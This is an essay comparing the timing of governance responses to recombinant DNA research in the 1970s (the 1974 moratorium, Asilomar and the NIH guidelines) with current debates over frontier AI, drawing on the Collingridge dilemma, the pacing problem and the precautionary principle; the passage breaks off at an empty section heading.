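# Timing of governance responses to emerging technologies: recombinant DNA and AI compared

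## What makes a response to a new technology early, late or well timed?

When a powerful new technology appears, scientists and governments have to decide whether and when to restrict it. If they act before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is, they may give up real benefits to avoid a hazard that does not exist. If they wait for evidence, the harm may arrive first, or so many people may come to depend on the technology that changing it is no longer practical. Biologists faced this choice over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and AI developers and governments face it now. Comparing the two cases can help show whether the people responsible moved too early, too late or at about the right pace.

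Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and can then copy it inside a living cell. The first experiments date from the early 1970s. Some biologists feared that a common gut bacterium carrying tumour virus genes or antibiotic resistance genes might escape from a laboratory and spread among people, and in 1974 they paused part of the work.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT. Fears about it are more varied than those about recombinant DNA. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists job losses, biased decisions, disinformation, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and a threat to humanity's survival. It also notes that some calls to halt AI research parallel the earlier calls to suspend genetic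 engineering experiments, so people already use the biological case as a precedent.

### Early compared with what?

A response can only be early or late relative to some other event, and writers on the subject often leave that event unstated. David Collingridge, the British scholar whose book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) did much to frame the debate, was himself not very specific about what "early" and "late" meant, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe. Three reference points are useful, and each gives a different measure:

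- The *warning interval* is the time from the first credible expert warning to the first restriction on the work.
- The *capability interval* is the time from the first working demonstration of the hazardous capability to the first restriction. It is negative if the restriction came first.
- The *harm interval* is the time from the first serious harm to the first restriction. It too is negative if the restriction came first.

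In an invented example, chemists warn in 2001 that a new kind of industrial enzyme could destroy crops if it escaped. A laboratory first makes such an enzyme in 2009, a government first restricts the work in 2011, and an escaped enzyme ruins a harvest in 2014. The warning interval is 2011 − 2001 = 10 years, which looks slow. The capability interval is 2011 − 2009 = 2 years, during which people could make the enzyme without restriction. The harm interval is 2011 − 2014 = −3 years, because the government acted before the enzyme did any damage. The same response could therefore be called ten years late, measured from the warning, or three years early, measured from the harm.

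Each measure has a weakness. A long warning interval may just mean that the warning came decades before anyone could build the technology. The capability interval requires knowing when the capability arrived, which is easier for a laboratory technique than for an ability that improves gradually. The harm interval cannot be calculated if no serious harm ever occurs, because there is no date to count from. People may also lengthen the warning interval unintentionally, because a warning that nobody took seriously starts to look credible after a disaster.

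### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma explains why good timing is hard. To avoid a technology's harms, society has to know what they are and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argues that these two conditions rarely hold together. At the start, when the technology is easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

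Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but change was hard because of what he called entrenchment. Many other technologies had come to depend on the car and would have to change with it.

Collingridge proposed a remedy for the dilemma, although people who cite the dilemma often write as though he thought control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation refer to the dilemma far more than they engage with the arguments around it. Collingridge gave up on prediction, including the kind of decision theory that assigns probabilities to outcomes, because he thought that people make early choices in ignorance of what will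 follow. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage before they fix it. In practice, Genus and Stirling explain, this means keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs, and being wary of projects with long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power or the space shuttle.

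On this view, a response can be well timed even if the people behind it misjudged the hazard. A temporary halt that the people who imposed it can lift after a year might be a good decision even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, provided the delay does little harm.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects to this remedy because the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires the very predictions that Collingridge ruled out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog from cars, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it. Croy argues that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer the correctable path to any other. He adds, however, that prediction comes in degrees. An electric car in 1990 was a new product, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Where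 knowledge is thin, he recommends that developers pursue a variety of options and make sure that some of them are correctable.

This seems right, and the historical record supports it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma against about forty years of cases, notes that a new technology often does harm in an old way. A new factory process may still burn fuel and leave chemical waste, and regulators know how those behave. Control in such cases usually lags but does catch up, which is good enough as long as the damage is reversible. Millions of dirty cars, for example, went on the road before anyone cleaned them up.

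The same article places recombinant DNA and AI in quite different positions. With recombinant DNA, very little was known about the risk, but control was strong because the hazard came from research, public agencies funded much of that research, and the scientists formed a small, closely connected community. The article lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities. That makes the risks harder to know and makes rules more likely to catch harmless work and miss dangerous work. The article predates today's frontier models, and a rule that applies only to the most capable models avoids part of this problem, but not all of it, because one such model can write a sonnet or look for flaws in a bank's software.

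### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. It is separate from Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns what people know and what they can still change, and it can make a response late even when lawmakers understand the hazard well. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to revise their rules, and courts can be slower still. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, took legal action to stop it, claiming that it might destroy the Earth. The European Court of Human Rights declined to delay the start, and a spokesperson said that a decision on the merits could take several years.

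Andrew Askland's introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) uses privacy law as an example of this gap. Lawmakers write rules for an information technology as it exists at the time. When the technology changes, the wording of those rules doesn't cover the new practices. As a result, some activities fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others have no rules at all.

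*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, argues that timing also depends on society and politics, because citizens absorb new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, while government has become worse at adapting. If that is correct, the same technology could get a prompt response in one decade and a slow one in another.

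The pacing problem also complicates comparisons in calendar years. A capability interval of two years is short if the technology barely changes in that time, but if developers release a much stronger version every few months, the eventual rule may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to say when regulators should act without waiting for proof. It grew out of German environmental policy in the mid-1970s, about the same time as the debate over recombinant DNA. It has twenty or more definitions, ranging from weak to strong, according to an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

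The weak form of the precautionary principle removes an excuse for delay. Its standard text, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone objects to this. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) attacks the stronger versions but calls the weak ones quite sensible.

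The strong form of the precautionary principle moves the burden of proof. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists adopted a well-known version at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998. According to the text on the Science and Environmental Health Network's website, the proponent of an activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defines the strong form in two parts: regulation should apply by default when an activity poses serious threats to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand those threats, and the proponent has to overcome that default.

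The choice between these forms directly affects timing. If a company must show that a product is safe before selling it, the restriction exists before the product does. If an agency must first show that the product is dangerous, the restriction will usually come after people have started using it. Sachs cites the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and argues that this burden crippled chemical regulation.

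Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the main case against the strong form of the principle. He argues that it gives no direction because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Holding back a new drug until the tests are finished protects patients from a bad drug, but it also keeps a good drug from patients who need it now. A principle that forbids creating risk would forbid both approval and delay. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For instance, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and assume that nature is safer than technology.

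Sachs replies that strong precaution already works in American law, in areas such as drug approval. He argues that regulators can still weigh costs and benefits, but the company has to supply the evidence.

Sunstein and Sachs disagree less than their language suggests. Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to spend a good deal to prevent a small chance of disaster, and Sachs accepts that the strong principle should not govern every risk. They disagree mostly about who should have to produce the evidence, and for which kinds of hazard. Sachs thinks the strong principle fits best where nobody can say how severe or how frequent the harm would be.

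The argument has carried over to AI with little change. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on applying the principle to AI, quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, as saying that a proposed California law for frontier models would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". From the opposite side, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) faults regulators for putting off decisions until the evidence is sufficient without saying what would be sufficient. That seems a fair complaint whichever form of the principle one prefers, because without a threshold fixed in advance it is very hard to tell whether regulators are waiting for evidence or just failing to decide.

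### Reasonable then, or right in hindsight?

Calling a response well timed can mean that its timing was reasonable given what people knew when they acted, or that its timing looks right once the outcome is known.

In physics, one decision turned out well but may not have been reasonable when it was made. Before accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN began colliding heavy nuclei, a few experts thought there was some chance that the collisions would set off a process that would destroy the Earth, and that this needed serious study. Others thought the idea far-fetched or impossible. After assessments of the risk, the experiments went ahead and caused no catastrophe. In hindsight, a ban would have blocked a lot of research and prevented no harm. It is less clear whether going ahead was reasonable at the time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts that comparisons with better-known processes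 could put only very weak upper limits on the probability of catastrophe. The assessments may have been sound, or they may have been closer to a ritual, in which case the decision was a gamble that happened to turn out well. The article leaves the same doubt open about recombinant DNA.

A precaution is also not a mistake just because the harm it guards against never happens. For example, buying fire insurance for thirty years can be a sensible decision even if there is never a fire.

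Sometimes a response changes the outcome by which people later judge it. After the Fukushima reactor failures of 2011, the projected number of deaths from radiation was roughly zero, partly because the authorities evacuated the surrounding communities. The evacuation led to about fifty deaths among ill and elderly people. Anyone who looked only at the radiation figure might conclude that there had been no danger.

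Nobody can calculate the harm interval until the harm occurs. People at the time could in principle have tracked the other two intervals.

### Promises and rules

Restrictions can be voluntary commitments, which researchers or companies make publicly and no law enforces, or binding rules, which are backed by law or by the withdrawal of funding. A field can be quick to adopt one kind and slow to adopt the other.

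In a variation on the hypothetical enzyme example, the leading laboratories promised in 2003 not to make the enzyme. The company that made it in 2009 had never joined the promise, and the government's rule still dates from 2011.

| | Counting from the 2003 promise | Counting from the 2011 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warning interval | 2 years | 10 years |
| Capability interval | −6 years | 2 years |
| Harm interval | −11 years | −3 years |

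By the measure in the left-hand column, this field responded remarkably quickly. It would be misleading to omit that column, since the promise may have delayed the enzyme by several years, or to report it alone, since the promise did not stop the one company that mattered.

In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant argues for governing AI through "soft law", meaning standards and commitments that governments do not directly enforce. He concedes that soft law is far from perfect but, borrowing the old line about democracy, calls it the worst form of governance except for all the others. Its advantage is speed, because a group of laboratories can agree on something in weeks without waiting for a legislature. Binding rules also have limits. A rule enforced by withdrawing public money binds only the people who take the money, and a private company can ignore it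 unless a law or the example of the public agencies leads it to follow.

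## How did biologists come to pause their own experiments in 1974?

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA work was voluntary. Eleven American biologists proposed it in a letter to scientific journals. It grew out of an argument three years earlier about one experiment planned in the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University.

### Berg's experiment and Pollack's telephone call

Berg hoped to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry genes into mammalian cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined his laboratory in December 1970, planned instead to put SV40 DNA into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. She would attach it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. If this worked, the bacteria would multiply and produce enough copies of the virus's genes for researchers to study how those genes caused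 cancer.

*E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, also lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Mertz described her plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island. Her instructor, the virologist Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg on 28 June. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), writes that Pollack told Berg to choose a virus that does not grow in "a bug that grows in your gut" and reminded him that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells.

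Berg was furious at first. In Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute, Mertz remembers him asking who "this kook" was. He then asked friends and colleagues about the experiment, and several doubted that it was a good idea. Berg found no hard evidence of danger, but he could not convince himself that the risk was zero. He later said that he would have taken the risk if he had been the only person exposed, but he doubted he had the right to take it for the people who worked around him.

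Berg put off the *E. coli* step in late 1971 (Fredrickson places the decision in the autumn, the podcast in December). By then his colleague David Jackson had joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, making the first recombinant DNA from two unrelated species. Nobody in the laboratory put it into a living cell. Mertz has given different accounts of her part in the decision. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) reports, based on a 1977 interview, that she told Berg she would not pursue the project, partly because she was uneasy about genetic engineering in general. On the podcast, almost fifty years later, she recalled her distress at other people stopping a project she thought was really good.

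Berg also asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. It took place in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, two years before the more famous conference there. About a hundred scientists reviewed the evidence and found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in people. Several million people had received SV40 through contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

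The participants argued about how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead might easily be people with no connection to the work. Around the same time, Berg had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and Yi reports that all of them had been exposed. None had fallen ill. The tests gave no evidence that SV40 was dangerous to people, but they showed that ordinary laboratory practice was not keeping the virus away from the staff.

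### How joining DNA became easy

Unrelated organisms rarely exchange genes in nature. According to Cohen's *The Manipulation of Genes*, natural barriers normally prevent it, but biologists still understood those barriers poorly. Gene splicing bypasses them. A biologist cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, inserts a piece of DNA from another organism, and seals the joins with a second enzyme. The biologist then mixes the altered plasmids with bacteria, some of which take them up. Each of those bacteria copies the plasmid whenever it divides, so a single cell can produce a colony, called a clone, in which every member carries the foreign DNA.

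Joining the pieces was the difficult part. The method Berg's laboratory used in 1971 needed six enzymes, and Mertz thought probably nobody outside Stanford had all six. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated a new cutting enzyme, EcoRI. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, found that it cut SV40 DNA at only one place. Mertz and Ronald Davis then discovered that EcoRI leaves a short single strand hanging from each cut end. These strands match one another whatever organism the DNA came from, so any two pieces cut by the enzyme will pair up on their own, and a second enzyme can seal them.

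Mertz said that needing two enzymes instead of six turned a technique confined to one university into something "a bright high school student might be able to do". In June 1972 she used the simpler method to join SV40 to a plasmid, one step short of the experiment Pollack had objected to. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put the product into *E. coli*, she answered that she had sterilised it because of the possible hazard.

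Stanley Cohen, who worked down the corridor from Berg, studied the plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. At a conference in Hawaii in November 1972, he and Boyer agreed to collaborate. By March 1973 they had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different drugs, put the combination into *E. coli*, and shown that the bacteria copied it. They then worked with Morrow on frog DNA, and by October the three had shown that *E. coli* would copy it and transcribe it into RNA, the first stage of reading it.

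The alarm that followed arose because more people could now make recombinant DNA, not because of a laboratory accident. Nobody had fallen ill from it or yet used it to make a dangerous organism. While Stanford was the only place with the technique, Berg could keep SV40 out of *E. coli* by deciding not to put it there. Once any competent laboratory could do the work with a plasmid and two enzymes, his restraint could protect people only if other scientists shared it.

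Not all scientists shared Berg's concern. Other laboratories began asking for plasmids, and according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the requests came from scientists planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled.

### The vote at the Gordon Conference

The Gordon Conferences are informal summer meetings where specialists often discuss unpublished work. Boyer described the plasmid experiment at the one on nucleic acids, held in New Hampshire from 11 to 15 June 1973, although Cohen had wanted to keep it quiet until it was in print. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time for a discussion of the hazards.

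On Friday morning, with half a day of the conference left, the participants who were still there talked for about half an hour and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science. They also agreed to make the letter public.

Singer and Soll (1973) told the Academy's president that biologists could now join DNA from very different sources, and that the results might include new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend actions or guidelines if those seemed necessary, but did not ask anyone to stop work. In an early version they wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous". In the published letter they wrote "may prove hazardous", which more accurately described what was known.

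The Academy responded slowly. Singer and Söll's final letter was dated 17 July 1973, and *Science* published it in September. The Academy passed the matter to its Assembly of Life Sciences, which asked Singer who should lead a committee. She suggested Berg, who planned a one-day meeting for a small group. The group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974, nine months after the letter.

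Watson and David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT, were there. The group quickly settled on an international conference for the following February, but then realized that some of the experiments that worried them would probably happen first. Attempts to clone pieces of herpes virus DNA in *E. coli*, for example, were imminent. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University reportedly said that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments, and the group more or less did so.

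### What the July 1974 letter asked for

The committee released its letter at a press conference on 18 July 1974, and it appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Boyer and Cohen were among the eleven people who signed it. Later writers describe its terms in various ways. Some speak of a moratorium on recombinant DNA research as a whole, and others count three types of forbidden experiment. In the original, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types:

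- **Type 1: new plasmids for antibiotic resistance or toxins.** Scientists should not build plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, if those bacteria did not already have it. Nor should they build new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
- **Type 2: virus DNA.** Scientists should not link DNA from tumour viruses or any other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other virus DNA that can copy itself.

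The text lists two classes of experiment, though it is easy to count three by treating resistance and toxins separately. The virus class covers all animal viruses, so describing it as covering only tumour viruses is more misleading than miscounting the classes.

The committee made a weaker request about joining animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or bacterial viruses. It asked scientists to weigh such plans carefully, because the DNA of many animal cells contains sequences that also occur in some tumour viruses. The work with frog and fruit fly DNA belonged to this group, so the laboratories doing it could continue.

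The letter's signers asked the director of the NIH, the main public funder of this research, to set up an advisory committee. The committee would oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop procedures to limit the spread of the new molecules, and write guidelines for people who worked with them. The signers also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The signers conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that their proposal would delay some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end others. They set no end date for the moratorium, which would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Good containment would therefore be enough to lift it, even if the size of the risk remained unknown.

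### Did scientists comply?

Accounts of the moratorium usually say that every scientist complied. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of what the case might teach people who work on AI risk, states that scientists universally adhered to it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses almost the same words, but notes that many scientists protested against the letter. Since the moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors, these statements can only really mean that no breach came to light.

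Some evidence supports them. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop plasmid experiments he had already begun. He also argued for tighter limits in places. Scientists would also have found it hard to benefit from a secret violation, because they get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publication would have exposed them.

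An earlier promise among some of the same people, however, was not kept. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses he thought might be hazardous. The NIH later required anyone who wanted such material to sign an agreement on precautions, but Fredrickson reports that a number of those who signed did not honour it. The 1974 moratorium was probably easier to keep because it was much more public, covered only some experiments, and lasted about seven months before the conference reviewed it. I would say only that compliance was very good, as far as anyone knows.

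The moratorium did not slow the search for commercial uses. Cohen filed an invention disclosure with Stanford in June 1974, a few weeks before the letter came out. In November the university applied for a patent on the basic cloning method on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Yi reports that Berg knew about the application and feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Few of the people who went to Asilomar in February 1975 had heard of the application.

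### Who met at Asilomar, and what they left out

The Asilomar conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Attendance was by invitation, and Berg had the final say over the list. Most of the guests were molecular biologists who already worked with recombinant DNA or were considering it. A few came from companies such as Merck and General Electric, and there was a Soviet delegation. Journalists could attend every session if they filed no stories until the conference ended.

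Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of gene splicing. He thought the ethics and politics of altering people could obscure the technical discussion of biohazards. On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Critics have objected ever since to the choice of participants.

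### Three working groups and a panel of lawyers

Three working groups were assigned to draft proposals. The plasmid group, led by Richard Novick, wrote a long report that sorted experiments into many classes and recommended precautions for each. Several listeners disliked it. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, worried about its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked the panel members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Watson called for an end to the moratorium he had helped to start, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

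The animal virus group had misunderstood the schedule, so it arrived without a draft and wrote one on the Sunday night. Its two-page report recommended that most work go ahead under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis refused to sign and added a page of his own, arguing that scientists should also wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the group issued a new, unanimous report that accepted the need for both physical and biological containment.

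Donald Brown's group dealt with DNA from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Its members could imagine several ways such DNA might do harm, such as a gene making a bacterium produce a poison or helping it spread to new places. They had almost no data on how likely these harms were, and the experiments that might have provided the data were often the ones they proposed to restrict.

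Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, did the most to find a solution. He led a session on biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. If that worked, an escape would matter much less, and scientists could proceed without first settling how dangerous each experiment was. Some of the specialists on bacterial viruses stayed up that night and had drawn up a design for a safer carrier by morning.

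On the Wednesday evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, which in practice meant government and the law. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained that courts could hold a laboratory liable for an injury from its work, either for negligence or under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. He also suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final word on safety rules, because laboratory staff are workers. This alarmed the audience more than almost anything else that evening. In Fredrickson's account, the scientists left more determined to reach their own agreement, so fear of outside regulation evidently contributed to the result along with fear of infection.

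### The last morning

The organisers spent that night writing a provisional statement, and each participant had a copy when the final session opened at 8.30 on Thursday. Berg had until noon and hoped to avoid formal votes. Brenner forced one early by proposing the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority voted in favour. Participants disagreed more over the details, including definitions of hazard and levels of containment, and one man shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's statement.

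As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a vote on the whole provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, among them Cohen, Watson and Lederberg. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky say they opposed it too. Watson and Lederberg had both complained during the week that the proposals were too rigid, so the opposition should not be read as a call for stricter rules. Lewis was the most consistent advocate of more caution at the meeting.

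Cohen's complaint had some merit, because the participants had endorsed the main principles almost unanimously but had not voted on the final wording. After the conference the organisers redrafted the text to reflect the morning's votes and participants' later comments. The Academy approved the new version in May, and *Science* published it on 6 June 1975.

### Matching containment to risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* rests on two principles. Scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers admitted that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge and methods improved. They set out four levels of containment, and the table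 gives the main examples of each.

| Level of containment | Examples of work | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; DNA from frogs, insects and other cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
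| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses; DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Work that could produce an organism capable of severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on exit, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

These were minimum levels for typical cases. For example, frog DNA would need more protection if the gene made a toxin, and purified DNA with a known, harmless function could go into the low category whatever its source. Extending the antibiotic resistance of a bacterium that already caused human disease required moderate or high containment, depending on how dangerous the bacterium was.

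Under this scheme, scientists could in principle resume much of the work that the 1974 letter had asked them to defer. They could put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, as Mertz had planned, but generally only into a weakened strain. Such strains were still under development, so the pause continued for many virus experiments until someone produced a suitable host. The rules for mammalian DNA became stricter. In 1974 the committee had only urged scientists to weigh such work carefully, but they now needed a weakened host and a moderate-risk laboratory.

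The organisers still ruled out three kinds of experiment, because they thought that no existing host or laboratory could contain them safely:

- cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, meaning those in the upper classes of the US government's list of disease agents
- cloning DNA that contains toxin genes
- growing more than ten litres of culture with recombinant DNA that could make products harmful to people, animals or plants

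The ten-litre limit reflected a judgement that large volumes are riskier than small ones. It had little effect on basic research in 1975, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to manufacture a drug in bacteria.

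## How did governments turn the pause into rules, and how fast were the rules relaxed?

The Asilomar statement had no legal force, but the US government gave its recommendations some force through the NIH, which could attach conditions to its grants. On 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the conference, the NIH issued guidelines that the researchers it funded had to follow. Its announcement said the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). Five years later, the NIH exempted most recombinant DNA research from the guidelines.

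### Writing the guidelines

In October 1974, the NIH set up the advisory committee requested in the July letter. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met immediately after Asilomar and proposed using the conference's recommendations until it could write more detailed ones. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, describes what followed. The committee's July 1975 draft drew many critical letters, most of which called it too lax. A subcommittee rewrote it, and in December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH director Donald Fredrickson took the result to a public meeting in February 1976, where his advisers included specialists in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment.

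In 1976, the RAC's only non-scientist was Emmette Redford, a professor of government from Texas. Some members, including Roy Curtiss, worked with recombinant DNA themselves. The NIH added fourteen members in December 1978, six of whom were not biologists.

Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations partly because the NIH could revise guidelines more easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Guidelines were also more acceptable to scientists who were used to running their own research. He issued the guidelines before completing the environmental review that was supposed to come first under federal law, because he thought a hazardous organism was more likely to escape while there were no rules.

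### P1 to P4 and EK1 to EK3

For each permitted experiment in *E. coli*, the guidelines set two levels of containment, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

The physical levels, P1 to P4, roughly matched Asilomar's minimal, low, moderate and high levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches, where visitors could walk through and scientists could pipette by mouth. A P3 laboratory was closed off from the public parts of the building, and scientists had to do all work with open vessels in safety cabinets. P4 was a sealed facility of the kind built for the most dangerous epidemic diseases.

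The biological levels applied to K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut:

- *EK1* was ordinary K-12, used with plasmids that cannot transfer themselves to other bacteria, or with comparable bacterial viruses.
- *EK2* was a weakened system. Laboratory tests had to show that a gene carried on the plasmid or virus would survive outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million cells.
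- *EK3* was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

The strictness of the requirements depended mainly on where the DNA came from. In a "shotgun" experiment, a scientist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and clones the mixture without knowing what most of the pieces do. Shotgun experiments with primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, partly because primate tissue might contain viruses that infect people. Singer (1977) points out in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval. Anyone who wanted to clone DNA from adult human tissue this way therefore needed a P4 laboratory, and there were very few.

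Scientists could use lower containment levels if they knew more about the DNA they were working with. A shotgun experiment with bird DNA required P3 and EK2. If the scientist first purified a single fragment to 99 per cent and showed that it carried no harmful genes, the requirement could drop to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

These rules were considerably stricter than the Asilomar statement. Janet Mertz's plan to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, which the statement would have allowed at moderate containment, now needed P4 and EK2, at least until she could show that the cloned DNA was harmless. The NIH largely kept the three Asilomar bans, although the RAC could now allow exceptions to the ten-litre limit. It also told scientists not to attempt four other kinds of experiment for the time being:

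- cloning DNA from tumour viruses rated as a moderate risk
- making a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species
- giving microbes resistance to a drug that they do not acquire naturally, if this could compromise the drug's use
- releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA into the environment

The guidelines stated that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but not known for certain without data that mostly did not exist. The impact statement offered one theoretical reason for calm, that foreign genes would probably slow a bacterium's growth. In its worked example, an altered strain starts as 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival. After 207 generations, or a little over eight days at one generation an hour, the altered strain has fallen to one cell in a million. The calculation did not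 cover genes that helped the bacterium, such as one for antibiotic resistance.

Enforcement depended on grant money, since the penalty for breaking the rules was loss of funding. The scientist in charge had primary responsibility for safety, a committee at each university certified the facilities, and the NIH's grant reviewers checked the proposed containment. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had said they would apply the same rules to their grantees.

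An early breach at the University of California, San Francisco, showed how lenient this system could be. In 1977 scientists there cloned rat insulin genes using a plasmid the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The episode led to questions at a Senate hearing that November, but the laboratory kept its funding.

### The Cambridge dispute

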